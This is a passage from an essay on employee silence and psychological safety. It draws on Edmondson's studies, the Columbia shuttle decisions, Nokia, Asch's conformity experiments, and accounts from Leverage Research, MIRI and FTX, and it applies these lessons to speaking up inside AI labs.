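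In extreme cases, only one remedy works. If the employee is certain that nothing will change, *p* is zero, and even perfect protection from punishment gives her no reason to speak. If the chance of punishment is 30%, the expected harm is 15, which outweighs the benefit of 10 even if management is guaranteed to act. The calculation also assumes that she judges the odds calmly, but as Milliken and colleagues pointed out, frightened people recall frightening examples more easily and so may overestimate the danger.

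Knoll and colleagues measured the two kinds of silence separately. The table gives the coefficients from their combined model and the approximate share of variation that the model explained.

| | Silence from futility | Silence from fear |
|---|---|---|
| Openness of the team's manager | −0.69 | −0.40 |
| Belief in the learned rules | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Variation explained without the rules | 25% | 12% |
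| Variation explained with the rules | 34% | 27% |

The manager's openness mattered more for silence out of futility, and the learned rules mattered more for silence out of fear. This makes sense, because an employee can see fairly soon whether her manager acts on what she reports, but she can stay afraid despite years of decent treatment. However, the two kinds of silence often occurred together, and the same employees provided all the measures at one time.

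In some surveys, employees cite futility at least as often as fear as a reason for staying silent. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, which summarizes work by Detert, Burris and Harrison, reports that a quarter of respondents kept quiet about routine problems because they thought raising them would waste their time, while about 20% withheld even small suggestions out of fear. The belief that speaking up is futile is sometimes correct. According to Carrier Management (2014), several studies by Iacovou and his colleagues found cases in which employees took their concerns to executives with the power to stop a project but failed to change its course.

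Employees who withhold bad news out of fear need protection, which can include confidentiality, penalties for retaliation and public credit for people who brought bad news. If they stay quiet because they think speaking up is futile, managers need to respond to what they raise. Rosen argues in *Encouraging Voice Over Time* that making people feel safe is not enough, and that organizations also have to "close the loop" on employees' concerns. The answer can be no, as long as it comes with a reason and from someone who understood the question. Adding an anonymous form mostly just gives staff who feel ignored another way to raise concerns without getting an answer. Managers can find out which problem they have by asking people whether they got in trouble or never heard back the last time they raised something.

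### The requests for pictures of Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle *Columbia* took off on January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but could not tell how much damage it had done. The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) describes three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. Taking them would have required the Defense Department's help.

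Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed the launch film, made the first request to the shuttle manager Wayne Hale on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day, Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, phoned Lambert Austin, a senior manager at Johnson Space Center. The same day, Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who co-chaired the team assessing the damage, emailed his engineering manager, Paul Shack, to ask, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

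Hale and Austin both contacted the Defense Department. When Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard about this on the seventh day, she asked other managers whether anyone had a requirement for the pictures. None of them knew of one, and she stopped the request without asking the damage team why it wanted the pictures. Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, and shuttle managers thought the engineers wanted the pictures but the flight didn't need them.

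The engineers then heard that they had to show a "mandatory" need. The best evidence would have been pictures of the damage. They were in effect being asked to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA usually required proof that it was safe. Management was enforcing the learned rule about solid data.

Rocha drafted an email in which he called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", and cited the NASA posters that told staff to say so if something was not safe. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later told investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Other members of the team said they had expected ridicule if they pressed their doubts.

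On the ninth day the team presented its analysis, which found no danger to the flight but contained large uncertainties. A manager then summarized it aloud for Ham's team, and the summary omitted most of the uncertainties, as also happens when information passes between layers of an organization. *Columbia* broke up on its return on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

Hindsight makes it easy to judge the managers too harshly. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and the engineers themselves were unsure. Some managers also believed that nobody could repair serious damage in orbit, so pictures would be of little use. In a later study requested by the board, NASA judged that a rescue by the shuttle *Atlantis* would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

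Fear and deference explain why the email went unsent, but three people had already spoken up by then. One phone call from Ham asking Rocha what worried him would have helped more than further encouragement to speak. NASA later created a formal dissent procedure, which lets an engineer in Rocha's position appeal a refusal.

### Fear at two levels at Nokia

Nokia's engineers and middle managers had years to speak up, compared with about two weeks for the *Columbia* engineers. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Timo Vuori and Quy Huy, 2016) draws on 76 interviews to explain how Nokia lost the smartphone market between 2005 and 2010. Top managers feared competitors and investors, so they pressed for new phones quickly. Middle managers feared the top managers, some of whom shouted at people who brought bad news, so they gave optimistic accounts of the software's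 progress. The top managers then asked for still more, because they had heard that the work was going well and many lacked the technical knowledge to see that it wasn't.

People who look back on a famous failure have reasons to blame the atmosphere, and Nokia also faced very strong competitors. But the account suggests that the recipient of bad news may be frightened too, a possibility that the experiments with strangers leave out. An executive who is afraid of a rival's next release may react to a bad test result in a way that teaches people not to bring the next one, even without intending to punish anyone.

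## Psychological safety and how it varies with rank and time

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defined psychological safety as the shared belief that a team is safe for "interpersonal risk taking", such as reporting bad news or admitting a mistake. Nokia's middle managers learned to report less bad news after seeing executives shout at people who brought it. On other teams, people learn that they can admit mistakes when they see a colleague do so and get help.

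A friendly team may lack this belief. Edmondson pointed out that people in close-knit groups can be less willing to disagree. In a later article on misconceptions about psychological safety, summarized by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Edmondson and Michaela Kerrissey wrote that people on a safe team expect to hear hard truths but may still find the debates unpleasant.

### Seven statements and an average

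Edmondson measured psychological safety by asking team members to rate the accuracy of seven statements from 1 to 7. One was "It is safe to take a risk on this team." Another was "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." Agreement with the second statement indicates low safety, so she reversed its score, counting a 6 as a 2. Other statements concerned raising tough issues, asking colleagues for help, and whether anyone would deliberately undermine the respondent's work. A team's score is the average of its members' scores.

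A team can have a good average score for psychological safety even when one member is afraid to speak, so it helps to look at how far members' scores differ as well as at the average. If five members score 6 and the sixth scores 2, the team averages 5.33, slightly above the mean of 5.25 in Edmondson's study. That average is of little use if the sixth member is the one who ran the tests.

Scores are also hard to compare between studies. *The presence and potential impact of psychological safety in the healthcare setting*, a review of research from around the world, found that researchers used a huge variety of methods to evaluate psychological safety. A lab that scores 5.5 on its own questionnaire can't tell from that score alone whether it is doing well. But it can compare teams that answered the same questions, or the same team at different times.

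### More recorded errors on better-led wards

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), an earlier study of eight hospital units, found higher rates of detected drug errors where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. Edmondson had expected better-led units to have fewer errors.

Her explanation was that staff on these wards were more willing to report errors. In one unit, a nurse told her that because the drugs were so toxic, "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". A nurse in another unit of the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!" According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes, while those in the punitive units tended to wear business suits.

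A count of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and what share they report. Suppose one ward makes 20 errors and reports 90% of them, while another makes 30 and reports 30%. The first ward records 18 errors and the second records 9. An administrator who saw only these totals would treat the second ward as the better example, even though it made more errors.

Eight units are too few to show how much of the difference came from reporting. But even if the better-led units made somewhat more errors, their managers could work on the errors they knew about.

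The same ambiguity affects any count of reported problems at an AI lab, including calls to a hotline. If nobody on a testing team has reported a flawed evaluation in six months, the evaluations may be sound or the testers may be afraid. If reports triple after a new manager arrives, the work may have gotten worse or the team may have become more willing to report problems. To tell the difference, the lab needs a way to find errors that doesn't depend on staff reporting them. If outside reviewers repeat a random sample of evaluations and find ten faults, eight of which staff had already reported, the team probably reports about 80% of such faults. If staff had reported only two of the ten, a low count of reports would be a warning sign.

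### Fifty-one teams in one company

For the 1999 study, Edmondson surveyed 427 people on 51 teams at an American office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees, nearly as many as Anthropic had in September 2026. Managers who received each team's work rated the team separately.

Differences between teams in the same company accounted for roughly 39% of the variation in individual psychological safety scores, and differences between members of the same team accounted for the rest. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that psychological safety was "not an 'organizational culture' effect" but a feature of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people. A company-wide average is therefore a poor guide to whether members of an eight-person team that tests a model for dangerous abilities feel able to speak up.

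Psychologically safer teams did more of what Edmondson called learning behavior, which includes asking for feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions. Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the variation between teams in how much learning behavior members reported. Members who like their team may rate everything about it highly, so the outside managers' ratings of learning behavior are a better check. Psychological safety still accounted for 35% of the variation in those ratings.

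Managers who used the teams' work also rated teams with more learning behavior as performing better. Once Edmondson accounted for learning behavior, safety no longer had a reliable effect of its own on performance. Feeling safe seems to help a team mainly when its members use that safety to ask questions and admit errors.

Edmondson also expected teams with more confidence in their own ability to learn more. After she controlled for psychological safety, that confidence did not help predict members' own ratings of their team's learning and only slightly helped predict the outside ratings. A team of talented, confident researchers may still hide their mistakes from one another.

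A survey taken at one time can't show whether teams learn because they feel safe or feel safe because things have gone well. In 2017 Lance Frazier and colleagues combined 136 samples with more than 22,000 people and found that psychological safety was associated with more information sharing, more learning and better performance. This makes it unlikely that the result at the furniture company was a fluke, but combining many such surveys doesn't settle cause and effect, because they share the same limitation.

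### Lower rank, less safety

Hospitals are a good place to study rank because everybody there knows who outranks whom. *Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) surveyed staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the United States and Canada. Its main analysis covered doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists, who work together on the same patients every day. Doctors reported the most psychological safety, nurses less, and respiratory therapists the least.

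The published correlation implies that doctors scored, on average, only about half a point higher than the others on the seven-point scale, and rank explained only about 2% of the variation between individuals. In some units, all three professions felt about equally safe, while in others the doctors felt much safer than everyone else.

How safe nurses and therapists felt depended heavily on leader inclusiveness, which Nembhard and Edmondson defined as words and actions that invite and appreciate other people's contributions. One statement in their survey was that physicians ask for input from members of other professions. Where nurses and therapists rated the doctors in charge as more inclusive, they felt nearly as safe as the doctors did. Nembhard and Edmondson left out doctors' ratings of their own inclusiveness because leaders may feel inclusive when nobody else would agree. An AI lab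 that wants to know whether its research leads welcome disagreement should likewise ask the people who report to them.

Only 46% of the staff they contacted answered the survey, and people who feel unsafe may be especially reluctant to answer, so the true gap may be larger. Other hospital research has found similar patterns. Carnegie Mellon University described a later study of intensive care units in which staff who saw their leaders as more inclusive felt safer, while those under more job strain felt less safe. *Psychological safety, job satisfaction, and the intention to leave* found that early-career doctors in Germany felt least safe with their leaders and safest with their peers. This fits the experiments in which people shared bad news more readily with bystanders than with the person it concerned.

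In *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) concluded that leaders at all levels, from supervisors to senior managers, shape whether employees think it is safe or worthwhile to speak up. They conducted 89 interviews at a large high-technology company, choosing two manufacturing units and two research units. For each type, they chose one unit where employees had said on a company survey that they could speak up and one where employees had said they couldn't. Interviewees often brought up skip-level leaders, defined as those two to five levels above the employee.

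This can be true even if safety is local, as Edmondson holds. If a chief executive frightens everyone in a company equally, every team's score falls. Comparing teams within that company won't reveal the drop, only the differences that local managers make.

If each manager in a company of Anthropic's size has seven reports, the most junior staff are only five levels below the chief executive, who is therefore one of their skip-level leaders. Junior staff mostly see the chief executive in company meetings and written messages, and may judge from one irritable answer whether to ask another question. Some companies arrange meetings between employees and their managers' managers, but *Being Bypassed*, a small interview study of the practice at US technology companies, described research on it as scarce.

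### Newcomers start out feeling safe

Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson (2025), in *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, followed more than 10,000 US healthcare workers. They found that people in their first year felt psychologically safer than their longer-serving colleagues, but lost that advantage as they stayed.

Bransby and colleagues suggested that newcomers get a grace period. Nobody expects them to know how things work, so they can ask a basic question or admit confusion with little risk to their reputation. Later, colleagues assume they are competent, and the same question is riskier. A researcher who asks in her second week why the test allows only one attempt per task sounds curious, but if she asks after two years, people may wonder why she signed the last five reports.

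Psychological safety recovered slowly after the drop, and the data suggested that a full recovery could take 20 years or more, longer than any frontier lab has existed. Newcomers' sense of safety fell less in departments where people generally felt safe. But as people stayed longer, their sense of safety depended more on personal differences and less on the department, so a better climate may help veterans less than new hires.

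Other evidence on time is mixed. *Psychological Safety in Ghana* cites earlier research in which people with longer tenure felt safer, with correlations of about 0.27. Nembhard and Edmondson's hospital staff felt somewhat safer the more years they had worked in this kind of intensive care, after controlling for other factors, though the simple correlation was close to zero. The German doctors felt less safe the longer they had worked. In Edmondson's furniture company, members' time on their team made no reliable difference. *Years together don't make speaking up easier* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports a similar finding by Bård Fyhn and colleagues at the Norwegian School of Economics, that years of working together don't automatically make people feel safer.

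Some of the disagreement could come from who stays. If frightened people quit, the veterans who remain will look safe in a one-day survey, even if each of them feels less safe than when they joined. Bransby and colleagues followed the same people over time, which makes their result more convincing than a comparison of veterans with newcomers. However, according to CIPD, a professional body for human resources, their data ran from 2017 to 2021. The pandemic in the last two years may have strained relations in hospitals for reasons unrelated to tenure.

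### A staff made up mostly of recent hires

Based on the headcounts given earlier, most of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined since February. If they resembled the healthcare workers, most of the company was then in the grace period, and its average psychological safety score would have been high.

Suppose people score 5.8 in their first year and 5.2 after it. A company where 62% of staff are in their first year averages 5.57. When growth slows and only 10% are in their first year, the average falls to 5.26, even if every manager behaves as before. Fast growth can thus hide a decline in each group of hires until hiring slows. A lab would do better to follow the people hired in one quarter and compare their scores over time. It needs to record only the quarter in which each person joined, not their names.

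Newcomers often can't tell which results are unusual, and the experienced staff who can may feel less free to mention them. A manager can ask new hires at three months what has surprised them, before they learn which questions sound foolish. In a department of mostly new hires, though, few people have shown by example that speaking up remains safe after the first year.

None of these studies tests whether psychological safety falls as an organization grows. We can't infer an effect of size from the effects of rank and tenure, because a company of 60 also has junior staff and newcomers, and a company of 5,000 can contain teams whose members all feel safe. None of the studies surveyed an AI lab either. The closest comparison is the high-technology company that Detert and Treviño studied, and most of the other evidence comes from hospitals.

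### Leaders who share criticism they have received

Edmondson and Kerrissey mentioned a workplace psychological safety bill that the Rhode Island senate passed in 2024, but argued that a rule can't create psychological safety by telling people they must have it "or else". In the furniture company, psychological safety was higher on teams that had the information and resources they needed, and probably also on teams whose leaders were available to help with problems. One of the survey statements about resources was that the team "is kept in the dark" about plans affecting its work. Labs that restrict information for security reasons could have difficulty with this, but all these answers came from the same survey, so they can't show that secrecy lowers psychological safety.

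*Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain* (Coutifaris and Grant, 2021) provides better evidence, from an experiment. It compared seeking feedback from staff, which managers are often told to do, with sharing feedback, in which leaders tell their teams about criticism they have already received. A head of evaluations seeks feedback when she asks, "What could I do better?" and shares it when she says, "My last review said I dismiss results I didn't expect, and I'm trying to stop."

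In Coutifaris and Grant's first study, board members rated management teams as psychologically safer when the chief executive sought feedback or shared it. The researchers then randomly assigned leaders to do one or the other. A year later, sharing had raised teams' psychological safety, but seeking had not. Because the assignment was random, the difference is much harder to attribute to better leaders having chosen to share.

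Two years after the experiment, Coutifaris and Grant interviewed leaders and employees to find out why. Leaders who asked for criticism often became defensive or did nothing with it, so employees in effect learned that speaking up was futile, and the openness faded. Leaders who shared criticism they had received had publicly committed to continuing, and employees responded with criticism that leaders could act on. Sharing also didn't damage the leaders' reputations for competence, which is probably a manager's main worry about doing it.

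These results support sharing over asking alone, but they don't mean leaders should stop asking. A leader who asks, makes a change and tells the team about it avoids the problem the interviewees described. The experiment measured whether people felt safe, but people who feel safer may still hold back a particular warning. To check for this, a lab could have reviewers look for faults that staff had noticed but not reported, both before and after its managers try the practice.

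### Whether a team can feel too safe

*The Limits of Psychological Safety* (Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli, 2023) reports five studies in which moderate psychological safety was associated with better performance of assigned tasks, but performance declined at high levels of safety. The decline was smaller where team members held one another accountable. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*, Cappelli gave the example of a nurse who tries a new way to administer medicine when patients need the standard one.

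A training firm that promotes psychological safety published a critique of the paper. The firm objected that nursing is hardly routine work, that the downturns at high levels of psychological safety were very small and based on sparse data, and that they conflicted with some of the paper's own statistical models. The firm has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific, and they make the decline at high levels less certain than the benefit at moderate ones.

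A larger study, *When is psychological safety helpful in organizations?* (Higgins, Dobrow and colleagues, 2022), found that schools with higher psychological safety were less likely to meet their federal performance targets, while schools where teachers felt more accountable were more likely to. It used more than 170,000 survey responses from teachers at 545 New York City schools over three years. The best results over time came with relatively low safety and high accountability. Higgins and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggested that without accountability, people in a comfortable school can end up complaining freely about things that don't improve the work. But safety wasn't very low in absolute terms even in the low-safety group, so the study doesn't show that fear helps.

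Model testing includes some routine work. If a tester switches halfway through to a procedure she thinks is better, the results are hard to compare with last month's. A lab can require her to follow the procedure and still make it safe for her to say that it is flawed. It can also hold her accountable for reporting flaws, which would combine the accountability that helped the schools with the safety she needs to speak.

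Meeting a target is also a poor measure of candor. A team can release a model on time only because nobody mentioned a bad test result.

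## Conformity in small rationalist and effective altruist organizations

One might expect members of a fifteen-person group to speak freely, since they have few differences of rank and no layers of management to weaken a warning. Many AI safety organizations began at about that size, in two overlapping communities that prize honest argument. The rationalist community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's online essays about how to reason more accurately, and the effective altruism movement uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Groups that grew out of one or both communities include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded; the Centre for the Governance of AI; and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

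### Asch's lines and the effect of one ally

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch sat a student at a table with several others and asked each in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. The others were accomplices, strangers with no power over the student. In 12 of the 18 rounds, they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. Students tested with the group gave the wrong answer in about 37% of those rounds, and about three quarters did so at least once. People who did the task alone almost never made a mistake.

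When Asch had one accomplice give the right answer, conformity fell to about a quarter of its previous level. It also fell when the dissenter gave a different wrong answer, so part of the benefit came from breaking the majority's unanimity. When a dissenter who had been giving the right answer later joined the majority, most of the conformity returned.

Bond and Smith's *Culture and Conformity* (1996) combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used this kind of task. It found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s and that it tended to be higher in collectivist countries. When Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader closely repeated the experiment in 2023, Swiss students still gave the wrong answer about a third of the time. Paying for correct answers reduced this to about a quarter. FORRT's *Conformity*, an open textbook chapter, cautions that results from college students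 judging lines may not apply to other people or other kinds of judgment.

People are probably more likely to conform on questions about AI than in Asch's task, where they could see the right answer by comparing lines. According to Macmillan's *Conformity*, another textbook chapter, people conform more when a question is hard or ambiguous, when they doubt their own ability, when they have to answer in front of the group, and when they badly want to belong to it. A new researcher whose admired colleagues ask her at dinner how soon AI will surpass humans may be in all four situations.

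### Mission, money and friends

A shared mission gives people a reason to agree, and it can also make speaking openly seem dangerous. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, because they thought open discussion of the subject could bring it sooner. Employees normally weigh the good they could do by speaking against the harm to themselves. Those who accept this argument must also consider harm to the whole world, and even a tiny chance of that can outweigh any good a blog post might do. Some technical information about AI probably is dangerous to publish, but a group can't easily find out whether it is withholding the right information if its members feel unable to discuss what to withhold.

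Dependence on a few funders makes dissent personally riskier. An engineer who offends one software company can apply to another with different investors, but an AI safety researcher's employer, the places she might go next and her chance of an independent grant may all depend on one funder. A commenter on the philosopher William MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024) wrote that Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed several of the movement's organizations, had only one donor important enough to hold it to account. The commenter regarded that donor, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), as nearly an insider.

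Friends and housemates create a gentler pressure. In *A personal reflection on SBF* (2023), Nate Soares, who led MIRI, described his acquaintance with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2018 Bankman-Fried lived a few blocks from Soares, employed several of his friends and briefly worked in the same office building. Soares later heard that Bankman-Fried had treated some of those friends badly. When the two met at a group house in Washington in 2022, Soares felt some discomfort, but not enough to raise it in front of everyone, and they had a good time.

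Respect for certain thinkers adds to these pressures, and people can defer to a leader even when the leader has told them not to. When Taylor doubted that human-level AI was coming soon, someone in the community told her she must think she was better at "meta-rationality" than Yudkowsky. She noted that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of settling a question.

Deference also makes it hard to tell how much evidence a group has. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) argues that people give too much weight to others' statements when those statements share a source or come from an unrepresentative group. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of human-level AI within ten years at 20%, and five colleagues tell her they expect it. If each has separate evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the forecast is right as if it is wrong, her odds should rise from 1:4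 to 8:1, or 89%. If all five are repeating the same talk, they have only one such piece of evidence, and her odds should rise only to 1:2, or 33%.

Taylor remembered something similar from a conference in early 2017, where an attendee said a "short timelines bug" was going around. A prominent researcher had apparently been persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away. AI has since advanced fast enough that this forecast looks reasonable, so a group can agree for poor reasons and still be right, though it won't know how confident to be.

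### When the doubters leave

*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes another way that groups become uniform. When the fastest atoms escape from a trap, the average energy of the rest falls. Yudkowsky argued that, similarly, the first people to leave a group after a shock are often its skeptics, who had been restraining the others. The group then becomes more extreme even if nobody who stays changes their mind.

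Suppose ten members rate their confidence in the group's plan at 95%, 90%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 30%. The average is 72%. If the two most doubtful members resign, the average rises to 81%. The member at 60%, previously a moderate, is now the group's biggest skeptic and may be the next to feel out of place.

The departures also leave the remaining doubters with fewer allies. If 20 people in a community of 100 doubt the plan, a doubter who meets with five randomly chosen colleagues has about a 66% chance of finding at least one other doubter. After ten doubters leave, the chance falls to about 42%. Both figures overstate the help she can expect, because the ally in Asch's experiments helped by speaking, and the other doubter may be waiting for her to speak first.

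Yudkowsky's evidence was anecdotal. He recalled a mailing list on transhumanism, the enhancement of people through technology, that shifted to the left after insults drove most of its libertarians away. He also cited followers of Ayn Rand who left after a scandal, and *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a group that expected flying saucers. In 2025 the historian Thomas Kelly used newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claim was false, because the group had dissolved and given up its beliefs instead of growing more committed. This weakens the claim that failed prophecies make groups more fanatical, but a group's average view would still become more extreme when its moderates leave. In a discussion titled *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example*, a commenter pointed out that the political scientist Russell Hardin had proposed the mechanism earlier.

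Yudkowsky advised waiting to expel a dissenter until well after it seems justified. He also suggested that a persistent, articulate contrarian makes people with milder disagreements look less odd. But he acknowledged that a technical field may make progress only when its members stop arguing over the basics with everyone who turns up. An AI safety group that constantly debated whether AI was dangerous would have little time for research.

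### Zoe Curzi on Leverage Research

Leverage Research was a nonprofit that studied psychology and other social sciences and aimed to improve the whole world. Between 2011 and 2019, the wider collaboration around it grew to almost 45 people. It drew on the same communities as AI safety groups, though AI safety wasn't its main focus, and it was small enough for everyone to know everyone.

In October 2021 a former member, Zoe Curzi, published an account of her time at Leverage. In passages that Taylor quoted, Curzi wrote that trainers did deep psychological work with people they also lived with, made funding decisions about or relied on for friendship. Superiors did this work on those below them, never the reverse. A supervisor told her in confidence that Leverage's leader, Geoff Anders, might be the best philosopher who had ever lived. Although Leverage had hardly any hierarchy on paper, a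 member who complained about a trainer could be risking her home, income and friendships.

In the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, someone who had visited for a couple of months in 2014 confirmed Curzi's account of the insularity, the 80-hour weeks and the plan to remake members' psychology. The visitor had not personally come across a nondisclosure agreement or the talk of "demons" that she described. The visitor wrote that, shortly after they began commenting openly, someone emailed to say that Anders had guessed they had written an earlier anonymous post. They had used a pseudonym to avoid trouble with friends who were closer to Leverage.

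BayAreaHuman, another pseudonymous writer, checked Curzi's report that Anders told her everyone else had signed an agreement about sharing information. Another member had not signed it either, and Matthew Fallshaw, who later led an inquiry for Leverage, wrote in an email that only "just over half" had. If Curzi's report of the conversation is accurate, she faced the kind of pressure Asch studied, but the group was not actually unanimous.

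Leverage's inquiry produced a milder picture of the organization as a whole. According to the LessWrong reference page *Leverage Research*, Fallshaw, a board member of a related organization, contacted 45 current and former members and interviewed 15. Almost all of them described their time as positive overall, though most also reported very difficult periods. They disagreed with Curzi's overall account but mostly thought she was honestly describing her own experience. The inquiry concluded that three to five of about 43 members may have had very negative experiences.

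That would be 7% to 12% of the group. The estimate comes from an inquiry run by an insider. Two thirds of the people contacted, possibly including some of the unhappiest, were not interviewed. But people with a grievance are more likely than others to write publicly. After Curzi's post, several rationalists offered $100,000 for negative information about Leverage, and later sensibly widened the offer to include positive information.

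Leverage's original collaboration disbanded more than two years before Curzi's criticism, so the criticism can't have caused Leverage's biggest reform. The collaboration's successor, which has about five staff, tried to solve the group's problems by becoming more like an ordinary workplace. It introduced clear reporting lines, set working hours and a separation between work and private life.

### Jessica Taylor on MIRI and CFAR

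Taylor published her account a few days after Curzi's. She wrote that she had said little in public until then, largely because she was afraid. Much of what she described was about MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely connected nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning.

According to Taylor, MIRI became very secretive about its research around 2017. Researchers were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that a project was secret. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. In a team of ten, such a rule replaces 45 possible conversations between colleagues with ten, all with the executive. Even a small group without extra layers of management can then have the main weakness of a hierarchy, which is that information has to pass through one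 person.

Taylor also described a psychotic break in October 2017, followed by months of severe depression, and argued that the social environment had contributed. She listed other mental health crises among people in or near the two organizations, but noted that some of these people were not employees, which made it hard to hold the organizations responsible. She had faced no pressure to sign a nondisclosure agreement and did not regret choosing MIRI over Google.

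The psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander replied that Taylor had left out important context. He attributed most of the crises to a separate circle around a former head of MIRI, which he said encouraged distrust of MIRI and the use of psychedelic drugs. He added that he lacked hard evidence for all of this. Both explanations are allegations about what caused several people's illnesses, and a public post and a comment on it can't settle that question. The existence of the secrecy rules is easier to establish, since Taylor had direct knowledge of them.

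In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor reported that her original post had a score above 200 before Alexander commented. By the time she wrote the follow-up, the post had fallen to 61 and his comment had reached 382. Readers may have learned something that rightly changed their minds, or they may have deferred to a better-known writer, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

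The open discussion improved the record. It drew more than 900 comments, and Taylor added corrections to her post after people she had written about replied. Soares, for example, clarified that in a plan Taylor had described, the small group acting to protect the world did not have to be MIRI. An internal complaint would have produced no public discussion or corrections. But the exchange took place four years after the events, and only because Curzi had spoken publicly first.

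### Warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried started the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 with money from effective altruist donors and a staff drawn mostly from the movement. In April 2018 its other four managers asked him to resign. He refused, and they left along with about half of the 30 employees. He then rebuilt the firm with a few close allies and founded FTX in 2019. FTX collapsed in November 2022, losing more than $8 billion of customers' money, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. The people who had pushed hardest for proper accounts had left before FTX existed, much as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

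Accounts conflict over what the movement's leaders heard about the split. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), former colleagues warned MacAskill and two other prominent figures in 2018 and 2019 that Bankman-Fried was dishonest and broke agreements. Sources told the magazine that leaders dismissed the concerns as ordinary startup squabbles or "he said-she said". One early employee had kept quiet because Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement made speaking up risky for anyone who wanted to work in it. None of the people who gave warnings had foreseen the fraud.

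MacAskill replied a year later that people had described Bankman-Fried to him as reckless, uninterested in management and bad at handling conflict, and had expected Alameda to fail. When it succeeded, he took this as a sign that they had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. After the collapse, several of those who had left told him that they had thought the same, and some had traded on FTX. A commenter noted that his list contained only complaints about competence, while TIME had reported complaints about ethics, and asked him to explain the difference.

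MacAskill's account shows how a failed prediction can discredit a sound observation. The critics had said that Bankman-Fried was reckless and that his firm would fail. The firm's success was good evidence against their prediction but poor evidence that he wasn't reckless, because reckless traders sometimes make fortunes. Another commenter objected that the former staff's later dealings with FTX proved little, since staying close to FTX also meant staying close to its money. FTX's charitable fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months of 2022.

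Ben West, who left Alameda in the 2018 split, disputed some of the darker details in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* (2023). He thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive, but said he had been free to tell job applicants not to join, and had done so. His severance agreement contained no promise to avoid criticism. Soares had the impression that a friend who left was bound by such a promise, which may not have existed, so he did not press for details.

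Soares also described misunderstanding a warning. In late 2020 the friend asked him whether it would be good or bad if Bankman-Fried became very successful. Soares thought the friend was asking whether Bankman-Fried secretly had selfish aims, and answered that success would probably be good. The friend meant that Bankman-Fried did harm in pursuit of good aims. Soares encouraged the friend to speak publicly and offered support, but the friend had already told others in the community without effect. People in a movement that selects for good intentions may be especially likely to mistake a complaint about someone's conduct for an attack on his motives.

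### Stating a probability

Rationalists and effective altruists often put numbers on their beliefs, which should help with candor. It is easier to notice someone softening an estimate of "10% a year" than a vague statement like "I'm a bit worried about FTX." In November 2021, one commenter on MacAskill's post had written down a 10% annual chance that FTX's customers would lose money, though the commenter was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud.

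A charity that expected three years of funding from FTX could have used the 10% annual risk to estimate a 27% chance of collapse within that time, enough to justify holding large reserves. At 1.3% a year, the forecast at one point on the forecasting site Metaculus, the chance would have been about 4%.

But the commenter lowered the estimate to 5% in March 2022, after FTX had attracted well-known investors and passed an audit, and later lost some savings in the bankruptcy. The commenter had also told someone about several specific worries, including reckless spending, and later found that this person had forgotten most of them. Others were too busy to talk or feared sharing sensitive information. Several people each had part of the information, the commenter wrote, but nobody put it together. A company has the same problem when three teams each see one odd result, but it has a manager whose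 job is to collect them. When another reader asked who in the movement had been responsible for checking on Bankman-Fried, the answers suggested that nobody had been.

### Anonymous critics and paid ones

In January 2023, about ten effective altruists published *Doing EA Better* under the name ConcernedEAs. They criticized how the movement handled power, expertise and governance. Each had arrived at most of the criticisms alone before learning in conversation that others agreed.

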